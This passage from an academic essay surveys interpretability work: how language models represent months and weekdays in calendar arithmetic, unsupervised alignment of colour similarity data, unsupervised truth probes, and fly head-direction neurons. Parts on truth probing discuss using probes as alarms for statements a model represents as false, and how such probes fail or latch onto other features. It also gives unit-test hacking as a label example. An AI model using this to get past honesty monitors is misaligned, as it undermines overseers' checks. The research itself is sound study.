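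### Replacing one day's point by another

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave models prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They used every starting month with every interval from one to twelve, which makes 144 questions, and asked 49 similar questions about weekdays. They took the month or day name with the highest score as the answer:

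| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2, an older and smaller model, also has circles of days and months, but it did about as well as guessing at the calculations. So a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

To find out whether the other two models use their circles, Engels and colleagues replaced one day's point by another. For weekdays, the procedure was as follows:

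1. They recorded the activations at the name of the starting day in all 49 prompts and kept the five directions in which these varied most.
2. They numbered the days from 0 to 6 and gave day a the target point (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)). They then fitted a linear map, called a circular probe, that sends each activation as close as possible to the target for its day.
3. To replace Monday with Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's target point on the circle, set the rest of it to its average over all prompts, and let the network continue.

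If the later layers get the day from the circle, the model should now answer as if the question had been about Thursday. In the early layers, moving the point changed the scores almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the new day. The match was closest for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

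The probe depends on the labels in step 2, but not on which day is number 0. If we start from Tuesday, all the targets turn by a seventh of a circle, the fitted map turns with them, and each replacement puts exactly the same activation into the network. The experimenters still supply anchors at both the input and the output, because they need to know which activations came from the word "Monday" and, to score the result, which output is the word "Thursday".

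Engels and colleagues concluded that the models use these circles to solve the calendar problems. Their experiment supports this for the first step, in which the model identifies the day or month in the question, but it doesn't show how the model then calculates the answer. Suppose the problem is to find the month six months after August, and replacing August's point on the circle with September's changes the answer from February to March. A model that moves halfway round the circle would produce this change, but so would a model that converts September to 9 and adds 6.

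### Adding six and eight

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the next steps in Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later version of Llama 3 8B. They used patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. For each part of a question, they searched for a few directions in activation space that carry only that part. For example, they copied the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If the patch carries only the month, the model should answer "December", which is two months after October.

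At the last position of the prompt, just before the neurons of layer 18, patches for the month had the expected result in 93% of test pairs, and patches for the interval in 98%. Just after those neurons, patches for the month mostly failed, but a patch could now transfer the answer with 85% success. So these neurons appear to combine the month with the interval. But Feucht and colleagues, using probes like those of Engels and colleagues, could not reliably find a circle of months at the last position until layers 22 to 25, although they found one at the name of the starting month in all layers.

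They then patched between calendar questions and plain addition. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". These patches worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly.

The reverse patch is more informative. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to print "14". Over 60% of such patches produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100, such as 114. They suggest that the model leaves the hundreds digit unspecified because calendar questions never need it. The patches never made the model print a month, and they produced different numbers for sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March.

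The model therefore represents 14 before it represents February, although 14 and 2, the number for February, would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

### Circles of two, five and ten

Llama-3.1-8B does use circles to add, much as small networks add angles in modular addition, but these circles don't have twelve places. A Fourier feature with period T puts the number n at the angle 2πn/T, so numbers that differ by T share a place. In plain addition, Feucht and colleagues found features with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. The following table shows the place of three sums on the circles with the shortest periods, with a twelve-month circle for comparison:

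| Sum | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (February) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 (April) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 (February) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

On the circles the model uses, 14 falls at the same points as 4 (April), not 2 (February). The model needs a circle with a longer period, such as 20, to tell 14 from 4.

To test whether these features affect calendar answers, Feucht and colleagues fitted probes to plain addition and used them to change the sum in other tasks. For example, four months after March gives the sum 4 + 3 = 7, so turning the circles to the positions for 6 should change the model's answer from "July" to "June". This worked on average, but only when they made the features ten times as strong as normal, and it largely failed for some questions, such as three months after January. They take this as a sign that these features alone may not fully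 control the later layers.

Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, that do most of the adding. Each responds periodically to the sum, with one of the periods above. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June, so it treats June as 6. Two others respond to whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only these two, the model gave more probability to the months just before and after the correct one.

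Switching off all 28 neurons reduced accuracy from 81% to 37% on months, 92% to 41% on weekdays, and 95% to 24% on plain addition. When only these neurons were left on in that layer, accuracy was 78%, 90% and 86%, respectively. So the model uses the same small group of neurons for all three tasks.

### Why the year has a first month

Six months after August and five months after September give the same sum, because 6 + 8 = 5 + 9. This shows that the calculation has no rotation symmetry. The months m are numbered from 1 to 12, and a is a relabelling that gives each month a different number from 1 to 12 while the intervals keep their meaning.

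1. For any interval k, the questions "k + 1 months after month m" and "k months after month m + 1" lead to the same sum.
2. If the relabelling preserves the calculation, the relabelled questions must also lead to the same sum, so (k + 1) + a(m) = k + a(m + 1).
3. Therefore a(m + 1) = a(m) + 1 for every m from 1 to 11. The only relabelling that satisfies this is a(m) = m, which leaves every month where it is.

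On a circle, the same condition has to hold only modulo 12, and all twelve shifts satisfy it. The difference comes from the end of the year, because replacing December with January lowers the sum by 11, while replacing August with September raises it by 1. The correct answer moves forward one month in both cases. So the questions and their correct answers have the symmetry of the circle, but the calculation that connects them doesn't.

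The model's mistakes also suggest that it treats January as the first month. Feucht and colleagues asked it about intervals of up to 24 months for months and up to 14 days for weekdays. Accuracy on months was 100% when the sum stayed within the year and 55% when it passed December. Accuracy on weekdays, counting Monday as the first day, was 95% when the sum stayed within the week and 65% when it passed Sunday. If the model moved round a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January.

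Part of this gap is due to long intervals, which always pass the end of the cycle. The percentages that Feucht and colleagues report allow us to separate the two effects:

| Type of question | Months correct | Weekdays correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sum stays within the cycle | 66 of 66 (100%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Sum passes the end, interval of at most one cycle | 52 of 78 (67%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |
| Sum passes the end, longer interval | 70 of 144 (49%) | 25 of 49 (51%) |

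With intervals of at most one cycle, the gap is still large for months but too small to mean much for weekdays.

Accuracy also depends on the model and the wording. Llama 3 8B made only one mistake in the months task of Engels and colleagues, so it got 77 of the 78 questions that pass December right. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) found 95% accuracy on the same task with Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Feucht and colleagues studied. Even if all its mistakes were on questions that pass December, it answered about nine in ten of those correctly. A model that adds ordinary numbers can get every answer right if it converts the sums to months reliably, so correct answers don't show that a model uses rotation.

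Uneven mistakes also don't show that a model counts from a first day. All 20 of Llama 3 8B's wrong weekday answers in the tests by Engels and colleagues were Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Its answer was Tuesday every time the question was what day comes one to six days after Thursday. This unevenness could come from a bias toward certain output words. The patches between calendar questions and plain addition are better evidence of how the model calculates.

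Even the patches don't show clearly how the model numbers the weekdays. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday results into addition problems, the printed sums were four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5. But changing the sum through the Fourier features worked best when the researchers counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They suspect the discrepancy arises because weekdays have no standard numbering, but they don't claim to understand how the model numbers them. We have good evidence that the model counts months from January, but not that it has a definite first day of the week.

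### Steering along the curve

The answer returns to a circle in the later layers. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied that circle at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations across questions with the same correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages in calendar order. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

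Along the curve from Tuesday to Friday, the most probable answer changed from Tuesday to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. Along straight lines, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how much the output probabilities differed from those the model normally produces. For weekdays, the total difference was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight lines. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

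They also worked backwards, choosing a smooth sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The curve fit these activations better than a straight line did (R² = 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays). So the shape of the circle matters for how the model produces its answer.

But the model has already done the addition by layer 28. Haim and McNamee found a similar split between layers in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Changing the starting month or the interval affected the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the state for the answer did so mainly in the last third. Gupta and colleagues steered on the same type of weekday question as Wurgaft and colleagues and found that the answer changed smoothly only when they intervened near the output.

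Smooth steering is not a sign of rotation symmetry. Wurgaft and colleagues found that steering along curves had the same advantage over straight lines for letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which lie on open curves with a first and a last point. They also used the known order of the days, months, letters and ages to fit the curves.

### The symmetry of a shape and the symmetry of its use

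A circle of twelve evenly spaced points looks the same after a turn of one month, but the neurons in layer 18 give different sums after that turn. To count the readings that fit a network, we therefore need the automorphisms of the structure the network uses, which may differ from those of the shape its activations form. The calculation could also have more symmetry than the shape. If a network stored the months at twelve scattered points and looked up its answers in a table that treats every month alike, the calculation would have all twelve shifts as symmetries even though the arrangement of points had none.

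This weakens the argument that the choice of month is harmless, which requires the algorithm to stay the same when we rename the months. The algorithm includes the fact that August is 8. If we shifted every month's name by one, so that August became "September", we would say that the network gives September the number 8. Our predictions would still be right, but we would be describing a different algorithm, in which the year starts in February.

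Egan's version of the view does better. The 28 neurons add in the same way whether the numbers come from months, hours or numerals, so we can explain what they do as addition and mention the months only in an informal gloss. But addition is only the middle of the calculation. To explain why the model prints "February", we also need to explain how it converts August to 8 and 14 to February, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how it does the second conversion.

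Mistakes are the most useful evidence for those who think that structure alone leaves content out. In the earlier example of a network whose answers are always a day late, no intervention could show whether the error was in processing the question or in producing the answer. Plain addition provides another check. When Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answers a question such as "twenty months after October", patching the result into an addition problem still gives the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, it is natural to say that the model had the right number and converted it to the wrong month. A defender of the harmless view can reply that this only predicts what the model will print after a patch, but the prediction now distinguishes two faults that looked the same before.

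The case of months best supports the view that contact with the world fixes content. The numerals are an extra interface that lets us tell that a state stands for 14 and not for 2 or 26. This interface helps less with weekdays, whose numbering is unclear.

These experiments count against the view that the content was never determinate, at least for the months in this calculation. That view requires a part of the model that uses only the intervals between months, but the neurons that add depend on each month's number. However, Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, and only questions that count forwards. To work out how many months there are between July and September, a model might compare two points on the circle directly, and that calculation could be the same for all twelve shifts.

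## What can be recovered from structure without labels

Researchers who steered a language model from the concept of Tuesday to that of Friday knew in advance which activations came from questions about Tuesday. An interpreter without such labels has only the relations among the system's states, such as the distances between them. How much the interpreter can recover from these relations depends on the symmetries of the domain.

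### Matching two systems by their distances

Suppose two people rate how different three colours look. For the first person, red and orange are 1 apart, orange and blue are 4 apart, and red and blue are 5 apart. The second person's colours are identified only by the letters X, Y and Z. Y and Z are 1 apart, X and Z are 4 apart, and X and Y are 5 apart. The only matching that preserves all three distances pairs red with Y, orange with Z and blue with X.

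Unsupervised alignment does the same for larger sets. Let D₁(i, j) be the distance between items i and j in the first system, and let D₂ give the distances in the second. A matching π assigns each item in the first system a counterpart in the second. The goal is to find the matching that minimizes the sum, over all pairs, of (D₁(i, j) − D₂(π(i), π(j)))². In the Gromov-Wasserstein version, an item may also divide its weight among several counterparts. The search can get stuck on a matching that no small change improves, so researchers repeat it from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest sum.

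If red and orange were 3 apart and orange and blue were also 3 apart, exchanging red and blue would preserve every distance, and two matchings would fit equally well. Xu and Kanan prove this for any automorphism σ of the first system's distances:

1. If we apply σ before π, the cost is the sum of (D₁(i, j) − D₂(π(σ(i)), π(σ(j))))².
2. Write k for σ(i) and l for σ(j). Since σ is one-to-one, k and l run through all the pairs as i and j do.
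3. Since σ preserves distances, D₁(i, j) = D₁(k, l). The cost is therefore the sum of (D₁(k, l) − D₂(π(k), π(l)))², which is the cost of π alone.

Neither more data nor a longer search can help the procedure choose between labelings that an automorphism maps onto each other. Better measurements of a symmetric set only bring the table of distances closer to perfect symmetry.

### Nine evenly spaced hues

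Xu and Kanan tested this on a published set of nine colours with evenly spaced hues and the same saturation and brightness. These colours form a regular ring in the HSV cylinder, a common model of colour. To check whether a longer search would fix failed alignments, Xu and Kanan simulated noisy measurements of such a ring and raised the number of starting points from 5 to 320. The average displacement of the colours from their correct places barely changed, from 0.638 to 0.623. For nine irregularly placed points with the same noise, the procedure found the correct matching at every number of starting points.

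The search on the ring could not single out one matching because 18 were equally good. In each of 300 repetitions, it returned one of these, a rotation or reflection of the ring, with a mismatch of 0.0000.

People's judgements of the nine colours did align, and more searching raised exact recovery from 62% to 100%. People do not see the hues as evenly spaced, so rotating the ring worsens the match by 0.26 for their judgements, compared with at most 0.003 in the HSV model. The relevant symmetry is therefore that of the relations within the system, which may be less symmetric than the stimuli.

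A ring of 72 hues has the same problem as a ring of 9. Xu and Kanan instead looked for sets of colours in which every large relabelling substantially changes the distances between colours. They measured the smallest change produced by any relabelling that moves at least half the colours by more than a quarter of the set's diameter. For the ring, this minimum is exactly zero. They ignored smaller relabellings because a large set always contains some almost identical colours, such as two similar reds, and confusing them does little harm.

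They then chose nine colours by this measure, using only theoretical models of colour, and tried them on 93 representations taken from the layers of 12 vision models. They split the units of each representation into two halves and aligned one half with the other, so the right answer was that every colour matches itself:

| Nine colours | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced hues | 75.3% (70 of 93) |
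| Random colours | 15.1% (14 of 93) |
| Colours chosen to make large relabellings costly | 2.2% (2 of 93) |

Exact recovery rose from 8.6% with the evenly spaced hues to 52.7% with the chosen set.

None of the 93 representations was perfectly symmetric, even for the evenly spaced hues, but near-symmetry was enough to make the search fail in most of them. This matters for the months in language models, where the right reading may fit only slightly better than its rivals. Small irregularities may not be enough to identify it. When Xu and Kanan used twelve striped patterns at evenly spaced angles, 51.6% of the alignments failed. Slightly disturbing the angles made no reliable difference, while a clearly uneven set cut the failures to 19.4%.

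### Ninety-three irregular colours

With an irregular set, alignment can work between systems as different as people and language models. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used 93 colours that vary in more than hue. They averaged ratings of colour differences from 426 people with typical colour vision. They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models from OpenAI, to rate the same pairs from the colours' hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. As a baseline, they calculated distances in two standard systems of colour coordinates, RGB and LAB. They used the colours' labels only afterwards, to count how many colours the procedure had matched with themselves:

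| Compared with people | Correlation of the distances | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Guessing would match 1.08% of the colours correctly. The LAB distances correlate with people's judgements better than GPT-3.5's do, yet they produce fewer correct matches. A correlation measures how well the distances agree when the colours are already matched correctly, so it does not show whether they agree better under the correct matching than under the wrong ones.

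The GPT-4 result is strong evidence that structure can be enough to tell 93 items apart. An irregular domain needs no anchors, because its only automorphism is the identity. But Kawakita and colleagues compared ratings and had no access to GPT-4's internal states. The alignment also relied on the assumption that both tables covered the same 93 colours. And GPT-4's "item 40" can be identified as a certain red only because people already know which of their own items is that red. If neither table had labels, the same alignment would show which items correspond, but not what any of them is.

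### When the data have no symmetry

Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, give a general condition for identifying the correct matching between two models of the same kind of data. They use the distances between all possible data points and how often each kind of point occurs. If and only if the data have no symmetry except the identity, the correct matching is the only one that preserves both distances and frequencies. They also prove that symmetries other than the identity are fragile. When data are spread evenly over a sphere, every rotation is a symmetry, but three small, well-placed bumps in the frequencies remove all the rotational and reflection symmetries.

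Symmetric data are mathematically exceptional, though people and training methods can produce them by design. Experimenters space their stimuli evenly, and calendar days are equally spaced. Syrota and colleagues note that some popular training methods push a model's states towards an even spread over a sphere, which would hide differences in the data. They avoid this by measuring the distance between two states by how much the decoded data change along the path between them. For image models, for example, they measure changes in the pixels.

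This method matched models of lung cells that were trained on sets with no cells in common. It found the right counterpart for up to 38% of ten thousand new cells, while guessing would be right for one in ten thousand. But the method computes distances using the part of each model that produces data, so it already relies on an output. An interpreter could also use that output to decode a state and look at the picture, much as one can type "Monday" to find its state.

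A near-symmetry can lead the method to match items incorrectly. Mirror images of faces are about as common as the originals, and reflecting all the photographs preserves the distances between them. The method succeeded in 28 of 35 trials on photographs of faces. In all seven failures, it matched faces with their mirror images, picking the mirror image first for 87% to 99% of the faces.

Syrota and colleagues also identify a case in which symmetry in the data doesn't prevent recovery. If two models encode the same random sample, an interpreter can recover exactly which points correspond, even when the sample is drawn uniformly from a sphere. A few random points on a sphere have no symmetry, because the distances between them all differ. This is consistent with Xu and Kanan's theorem, which concerns the symmetries of the items being compared. Their nine hues are a problem because the experimenters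 spaced them at regular intervals, which made the sample itself symmetric.

### Finding truth by consistency

The smallest domain with a symmetry has two members. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out which statements a model represents as true without telling the search which ones are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

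1. They turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both.
2. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do likewise for "No", so that the search does not simply find the last word.
3. They fit a probe, which is a direction in activation space with a formula that converts a position along it into a probability between 0 and 1.
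4. They choose the direction so that the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of the two statements add up to 1, and so that one of them is close to 0.

Step 4 minimises (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² plus the square of the smaller probability. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No". Reversing its direction gives 0.1 and 0.9, which have the same sum and the same smaller value. In general, reversal replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻, which leaves the first term unchanged. If the probabilities add up to 1, reversal swaps them, so the second term is unchanged too. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* reduces the consistency requirement to a linear equation that sets the product of the direction and the sum of the paired activations to zero. Reversing a direction doesn't change whether it satisfies this equation.

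The original formula is asymmetric when the probabilities don't add up to 1. For example, it scores 0.1 and 0.3 better than 0.9 and 0.7, because the smaller number is closer to 0. But this bias toward low probabilities has nothing to do with which end is true. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) call the asymmetry unmotivated and use a symmetric version.

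Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their formula does not determine which end means "true" and which means "false". To measure accuracy, they tried both assignments on the test questions and reported the better one. Their average of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers, therefore depends on one bit of information from the true labels. A single randomly chosen question with a known answer could supply that bit, but if the probe is right 71% of the time, the resulting assignment would be correct only 71% of the time.

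They also described a way to tell, without labels, which end means true. If two statements lie at opposite ends, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. This works in principle because exchanging true and false leaves negation unchanged but turns "and" into "or", as in Shagrir's electrical gate. However, the interpreter has to know which word in the input means "and", and that knowledge is what breaks the symmetry. Someone who also exchanged the meanings of "and" and "or" could keep the reversed reading.

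### Truth and its competitors

Farquhar and colleagues found that the two requirements allow many more solutions than the swap. A probe can satisfy both perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. It gives 1 to the "Yes" statement and 0 to the "No" statement when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. There are 2ⁿ such classifications of n questions, and only two are the truth and its reversal. This resembles Newman's objection more than the puzzle about Monday, because it leaves open what the states are about. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express every such feature, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what probes find in practice.

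"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" reports an experiment in which either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Several unsupervised methods then often sorted the prompts by which word had been added, and their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. When the prompt instead mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion rather than the reviewer's.

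*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that does not leave the ends unnamed. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable, meaning that it can infer each label from the others, and that contains no obvious contradictions. They give an example with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
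- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Each pair must contain one true and one false statement, which leaves four possible labellings. Labels are more predictable when honesty and correct code share the same one, which leaves two labellings. The choice between these depends on the model's understanding of "harmless" and of the labels "True" and "False".

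On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, this method reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for contrast-consistent search, even though Wen and colleagues scored the latter using the better of its two directions. When they started this method's search from labels that were all wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. If the reversed labelling were just as good for the model, such a start should often lead to it, so this result is evidence that "True" and "False" are not interchangeable for the model. However, the method did no better than guessing when the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun.

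*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) classifies this kind of search as unsupervised in itself, but semi-supervised if the model's earlier training counts as part of the method. Earlier training should count here, because the search gets the names of the two ends from the text the model was trained on.

As of 2026, the problem of other features competing with truth remains unsolved. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods they tested produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. None of the methods was reliable when another feature was more prominent than truth. They still chose the direction of their fully unsupervised probes by its score against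 the true labels.

Even correct labels can pick out the wrong feature if they include no cases where that feature and truth differ, and the same limit applies to any other interface. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model's prescribed answer was the true one in trials with an ally and the opposite in trials with a rival. A probe fitted only on ally trials can't distinguish "true" from "prescribed", because the labels are identical. The probe's score was how often it ranked a true case above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. It scored 0.006 on trials where the two features differed. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the two features, but it does show that the truth could be recovered.

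### The interpreter's ignorance and the network's content

A right matching may exist even when an interpreter can't find it. In Xu and Kanan's test with split representations, both halves responded to the same nine colours, so each colour had exactly one right counterpart. The procedure usually failed to find these counterparts when the hues were evenly spaced, but anyone who had recorded which colour was on the screen could have found them at once. The experiment measures what can be learned from distances and doesn't settle what content the states have.

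The argument that content was never determinate works only if a symmetry preserves all the relevant facts about a system. Unsupervised alignment uses only the distances, and contrast-consistent search uses only the activations for paired statements, so their failures do not support that argument. For true and false, the evidence points against it, since Wen and colleagues' models respond differently to the two words. The two ends differ in these models, but a consistency test cannot detect the difference.

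Critics who find content missing can use the same results, but their objection about symmetry applies only to some domains. Shared structure does not single out one reading of a hue ring or a pair of truth values, but it nearly does for 93 irregular colours. Landau and Keren's objection that geometry gives no standard of error is broader and applies even when the alignment is perfect.

The truth probe is a difficult case for the view that this freedom is harmless. An engineer might use the probe to raise an alarm whenever a model prints a statement that it represents as false. If the probe's true and false ends are swapped, the alarm sounds for statements the model represents as true and stays silent for those it represents as false. The engineer could restore the predictions by renaming everything, so that silence becomes the warning, but would first have to find out which end is which.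 The consistency of the probe's answers is not enough to determine that.

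## Brain networks whose surroundings are symmetric

Experimenters who record from an animal's brain also control what the animal sees, so they don't have to rely on the relations among its internal states. They can give it surroundings that look the same in two directions, observe its internal states, and then add a landmark that distinguishes the two directions.

### A bump of activity that turns with the fly

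Compass neurons form a ring near the centre of a fruit fly's brain. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) recorded these neurons while a fly walked on a floating ball with its head held in place. A screen around the fly showed a vertical stripe that moved as the fly turned, like a distant landmark. One stretch of the ring was active at any moment, and this "bump" of activity moved round the ring as the fly turned. The angle between the bump's position and the fly's heading, called the offset, differed from fly to fly.

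Compass neurons inhibit each other, which keeps the activity in one bump. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans et al., 2017) describes how a second group of neurons moves the bump. Some of these neurons respond when the fly turns left and others when it turns right. The two sets excite compass neurons a little to opposite sides of the bump, so it moves in opposite directions during left and right turns. Seelig and Jayaraman found that the bump follows the fly's turns even in darkness, though errors build up. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes stayed in place for more than 30 seconds.

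None of this depends on the offset. If the fly's heading is h and the offset is c, the bump is at h + c. When the fly turns from h₁ to h₂, the bump moves by h₂ − h₁ whatever c is. Researchers could therefore explain why there is one bump, why it moves and why it drifts before they knew any particular fly's offset, but they could not tell from the ring which way that fly was facing.

The turning signals remove some of the freedom in assigning headings to neurons. Without them, headings could increase in either direction round the ring. Left and right turns move the bump of activity in opposite directions, which rules out reflections. Rotations are still possible, because a left turn has the same effect wherever the bump starts.

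### How experience sets the offset

Visual neurons tie the bump to landmarks. Each responds to one part of the fly's field of view and inhibits compass neurons all around the ring. Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues (2019), in *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes*, and Fisher, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorimotor experience remaps visual input to a heading-direction network*, propose that a connection weakens when its two neurons are active together. If the bump is at the top of the ring when the stripe is straight ahead, the visual neurons for "straight ahead" gradually inhibit the top of the ring less, so the same view later draws the bump back there. If the bump had started at the bottom, the fly would have learned a different offset that worked equally well.

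Kim and colleagues tested this by imposing offsets. They used light to create an artificial bump at eight positions in turn, and moved the scene each time to keep the same angle between the two. After five minutes, the flies kept the new offset when they controlled the scene themselves. The procedure did not work in darkness.

The researchers then limited the artificial bump to half of the ring. The new offset still spread to the whole ring in 6 of 10 flies, and in 7 of 20 when training covered only a sixth of the ring. The turning signals probably carry the bump from the trained part into the rest, where the visual connections adjust to match. In the flies where the offset spread, anchoring part of the ring fixed the rest, much as anchoring one day of a directed week fixes all the others.

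Kim and colleagues could train the ring in mirror image, so that the moving scene drove the bump in the wrong direction. In their computer model, the turning signals eventually corrected the reversal. Their recordings were too short to show whether the same happens in flies.

More recent work separates the structure of the compass from its anchor to the surroundings. In *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity*, Plitt, Turner-Evans and colleagues (2025) studied neurons that use the chemical octopamine to signal the bump's position back to the visual neurons. When the researchers blocked octopamine production in these cells, the bump still moved with the fly's turns but no longer kept a consistent angle to a visual cue. In most normal flies, by contrast, the bump returned to its earlier offset when the cue reappeared after six minutes of darkness. Tanaka and Portugues found that in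 larval zebrafish, too, the offset differs between individuals and depends on experience.

A fly can steer with any compass offset as long as its goal is stored with the same offset. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (2026) describes neurons that appear to encode the fly's goal direction relative to its internal compass. If the fly stores the goal g as g + c, subtracting the bump's position, h + c, gives g − h, the turn the fly needs to make. The offset cancels, much as the multiplier does between the input and output tables of a modular addition network. But if the offset jumps by half a turn after the fly has stored its goal, the fly heads in the opposite direction.

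### A scene that repeats after half a turn

Seelig and Jayaraman also showed flies two identical stripes, placed so that the view was the same after half a turn. The ring still had only one bump, which mostly stayed tied to one stripe but in a few cases switched to the other.

Fisher and colleagues kept 19 flies in a similar scene for 20 minutes each. The offset switched back and forth between two values about 180° apart. When a fly made a full turn, the bump often went twice round one half of the ring and skipped the other half. Researchers can predict the 180° gap from the symmetry of the scene without knowing either offset, and Fisher and colleagues shifted all the flies' starting offsets to the same point when they plotted the results. But researchers cannot tell from the symmetry which of the two offsets a fly will have at a given moment.

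What the bump stands for in this scene depends on how it moves. While it skips half the ring, it visits each remaining position at two opposite headings. Swapping those headings doesn't change the present relation between the ring and the scene, so the bump seems to stand for either of them. Someone who thinks history determines content could reply that the position stood for one heading when the fly saw only one stripe, and still does.

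If the bump instead goes once round the ring for each full turn, its position distinguishes the two headings even though the views from them are identical. This relies on path integration, which tracks an animal's position or heading by adding up its movements. Suppose the view fits a heading of 40° or 220°, and the bump is where a heading of 60° would put it. The nearer candidate is 40°, so the view can be used to correct the 20° error. This works if the accumulated error is below 90°. With four identical views, the candidates are 90° apart and the error must stay below 45°.

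Memory can therefore serve as an interface, because it ties the present state to earlier contact with the world. When the present view fits two headings, memory can keep the bump at one of them. But if the error grows too large and the bump locks on to the wrong heading, the fly cannot detect the mistake from the view and has no other way to check the heading that the bump represents.

The difference between the two headings also affects behaviour. In *Flexible control of behavioral variability mediated by an internal representation*, Dan, Hulse and colleagues (2021) put flies in a scene with horizontal bars that were high in two opposite quarters and low in the other two. In most of the flies they recorded, the bump jumped between two offsets 180° apart. It jumped least often from the position where it spent the most time, and most often from the opposite position.

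Dan and colleagues also measured how long flies held each heading and which way they turned. The flies preferred two opposite headings, one more strongly than the other. A fly that steered by the pattern alone would have treated the two identical views alike, and a fly with a single goal and a stable compass would have preferred only one heading. The researchers explain the result by a single goal and a compass that sometimes jumps, which fits the calculation for a goal stored before the offset changes.

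A landmark that makes the scene asymmetric doesn't always restore a single reading at once. When Fisher and colleagues returned their flies to a scene with one stripe, the old offset sometimes came back immediately, but in about half the experiments it kept switching for several minutes or settled at a new value. Each heading now had a different view, but the fly's visual connections could still draw the bump to two places for each view. The requirement that an interface break the symmetry therefore applies here to the fly's learned connections as well as to the scene on the screen.

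The fly must also be able to detect the difference. Kim and colleagues found that the bump could reliably follow a scene with four identical objects when the objects were at different heights, but not when they were all at the same height.

### Disoriented animals in a rectangular room

A rectangular room also looks the same after half a turn. It has two corners with the long wall on the left and two with the long wall on the right, and the corners in each pair are diagonally opposite. *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals* (Cheng and Newcombe, 2005) points out that an animal would confuse all four corners if it ignored either the lengths of the walls or the difference between left and right.

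In Ken Cheng's 1986 experiment, each of three rats found cereal at a random place in a box measuring 120 by 60 cm and ate some of it. Cheng then removed the rat, and 90 seconds later it had to dig up the rest in an identical-looking box that he had turned at random. The walls differed in brightness, the corner panels had different textures, and two corners had a smell, so the rat had enough information to find the right place. Yet none of the rats dug there significantly more often than at the place half a turn away around the box's center.

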